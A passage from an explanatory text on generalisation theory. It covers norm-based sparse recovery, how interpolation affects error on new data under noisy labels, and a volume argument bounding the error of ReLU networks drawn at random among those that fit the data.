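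They proved an extreme version of this for noise-free data with far more dimensions than samples and few nonzero true weights. Their norm combines the sum of the absolute weights with the largest absolute weight. As they change the balance between the two, the solution switches abruptly from the true weights to weights with as much error as setting every weight to zero. The training error is negligible on both sides of the switch.

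Kur and colleagues show that when labels are noisy and the size of the weights is measured by the sum of their squares, allowing a small training error lowers the error on new data. The same holds for the sum of absolute values. For norms between these two, an exact fit can give a lower error on new data even with noisy labels, if there are many more dimensions than samples and the true weights are sparse enough.

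In experiments on linear networks with 2,000 samples and 10,000 dimensions, late improvements were larger when the true weights were sparser and when the starting weights favoured sparse solutions. Transformers trained on modular arithmetic also improved more at smaller output scales. This agrees qualitatively with the theory, but Kur and colleagues did not identify what sparsity means inside a transformer.

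### Exact fits drawn at random

A good fit does not always require an optimiser that prefers small weights. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that draws the weights of a large ReLU network uniformly at random from all bounded weights that fit the training data to within a small tolerance. They assume that a much smaller ReLU network could produce the same labels. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network misses the correct output by more than the tolerance is then at most proportional to

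(small width × small depth × large width × large depth)/n,

up to logarithmic factors.

The proof compares volumes in the space of weights. A large network can imitate the small one by using a few of its units and switching the others off with negative biases. The weights leading out of the inactive units can take any allowed value, so the imitations occupy a large volume. Weights that give the wrong output on a fraction t of all inputs fit n independent samples with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ. As n grows, the average volume of such weights that still fit the data shrinks exponentially and eventually falls below that of the imitations.

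For a large network of width 1,000 and depth 10 and a small one of width 10 and depth 2, the product of the widths and depths is 200,000. The large network has about ten million weights, so a bound based on its full size would require far more samples. Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels, which the random network must fit too. This adds a term proportional to the share of wrong labels times the large network's width times the small network's depth, so the guarantee is useful only if that share is small.

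Drawing weights this way is not feasible in practice, and Madhow and Wang call this unrealistic learning rule the main limitation of their work. The result also depends on there being a small network that reproduces the labels. Random labels generally have no such network, so the theorem does not conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose networks fitted random labels but did no better than chance on new images.
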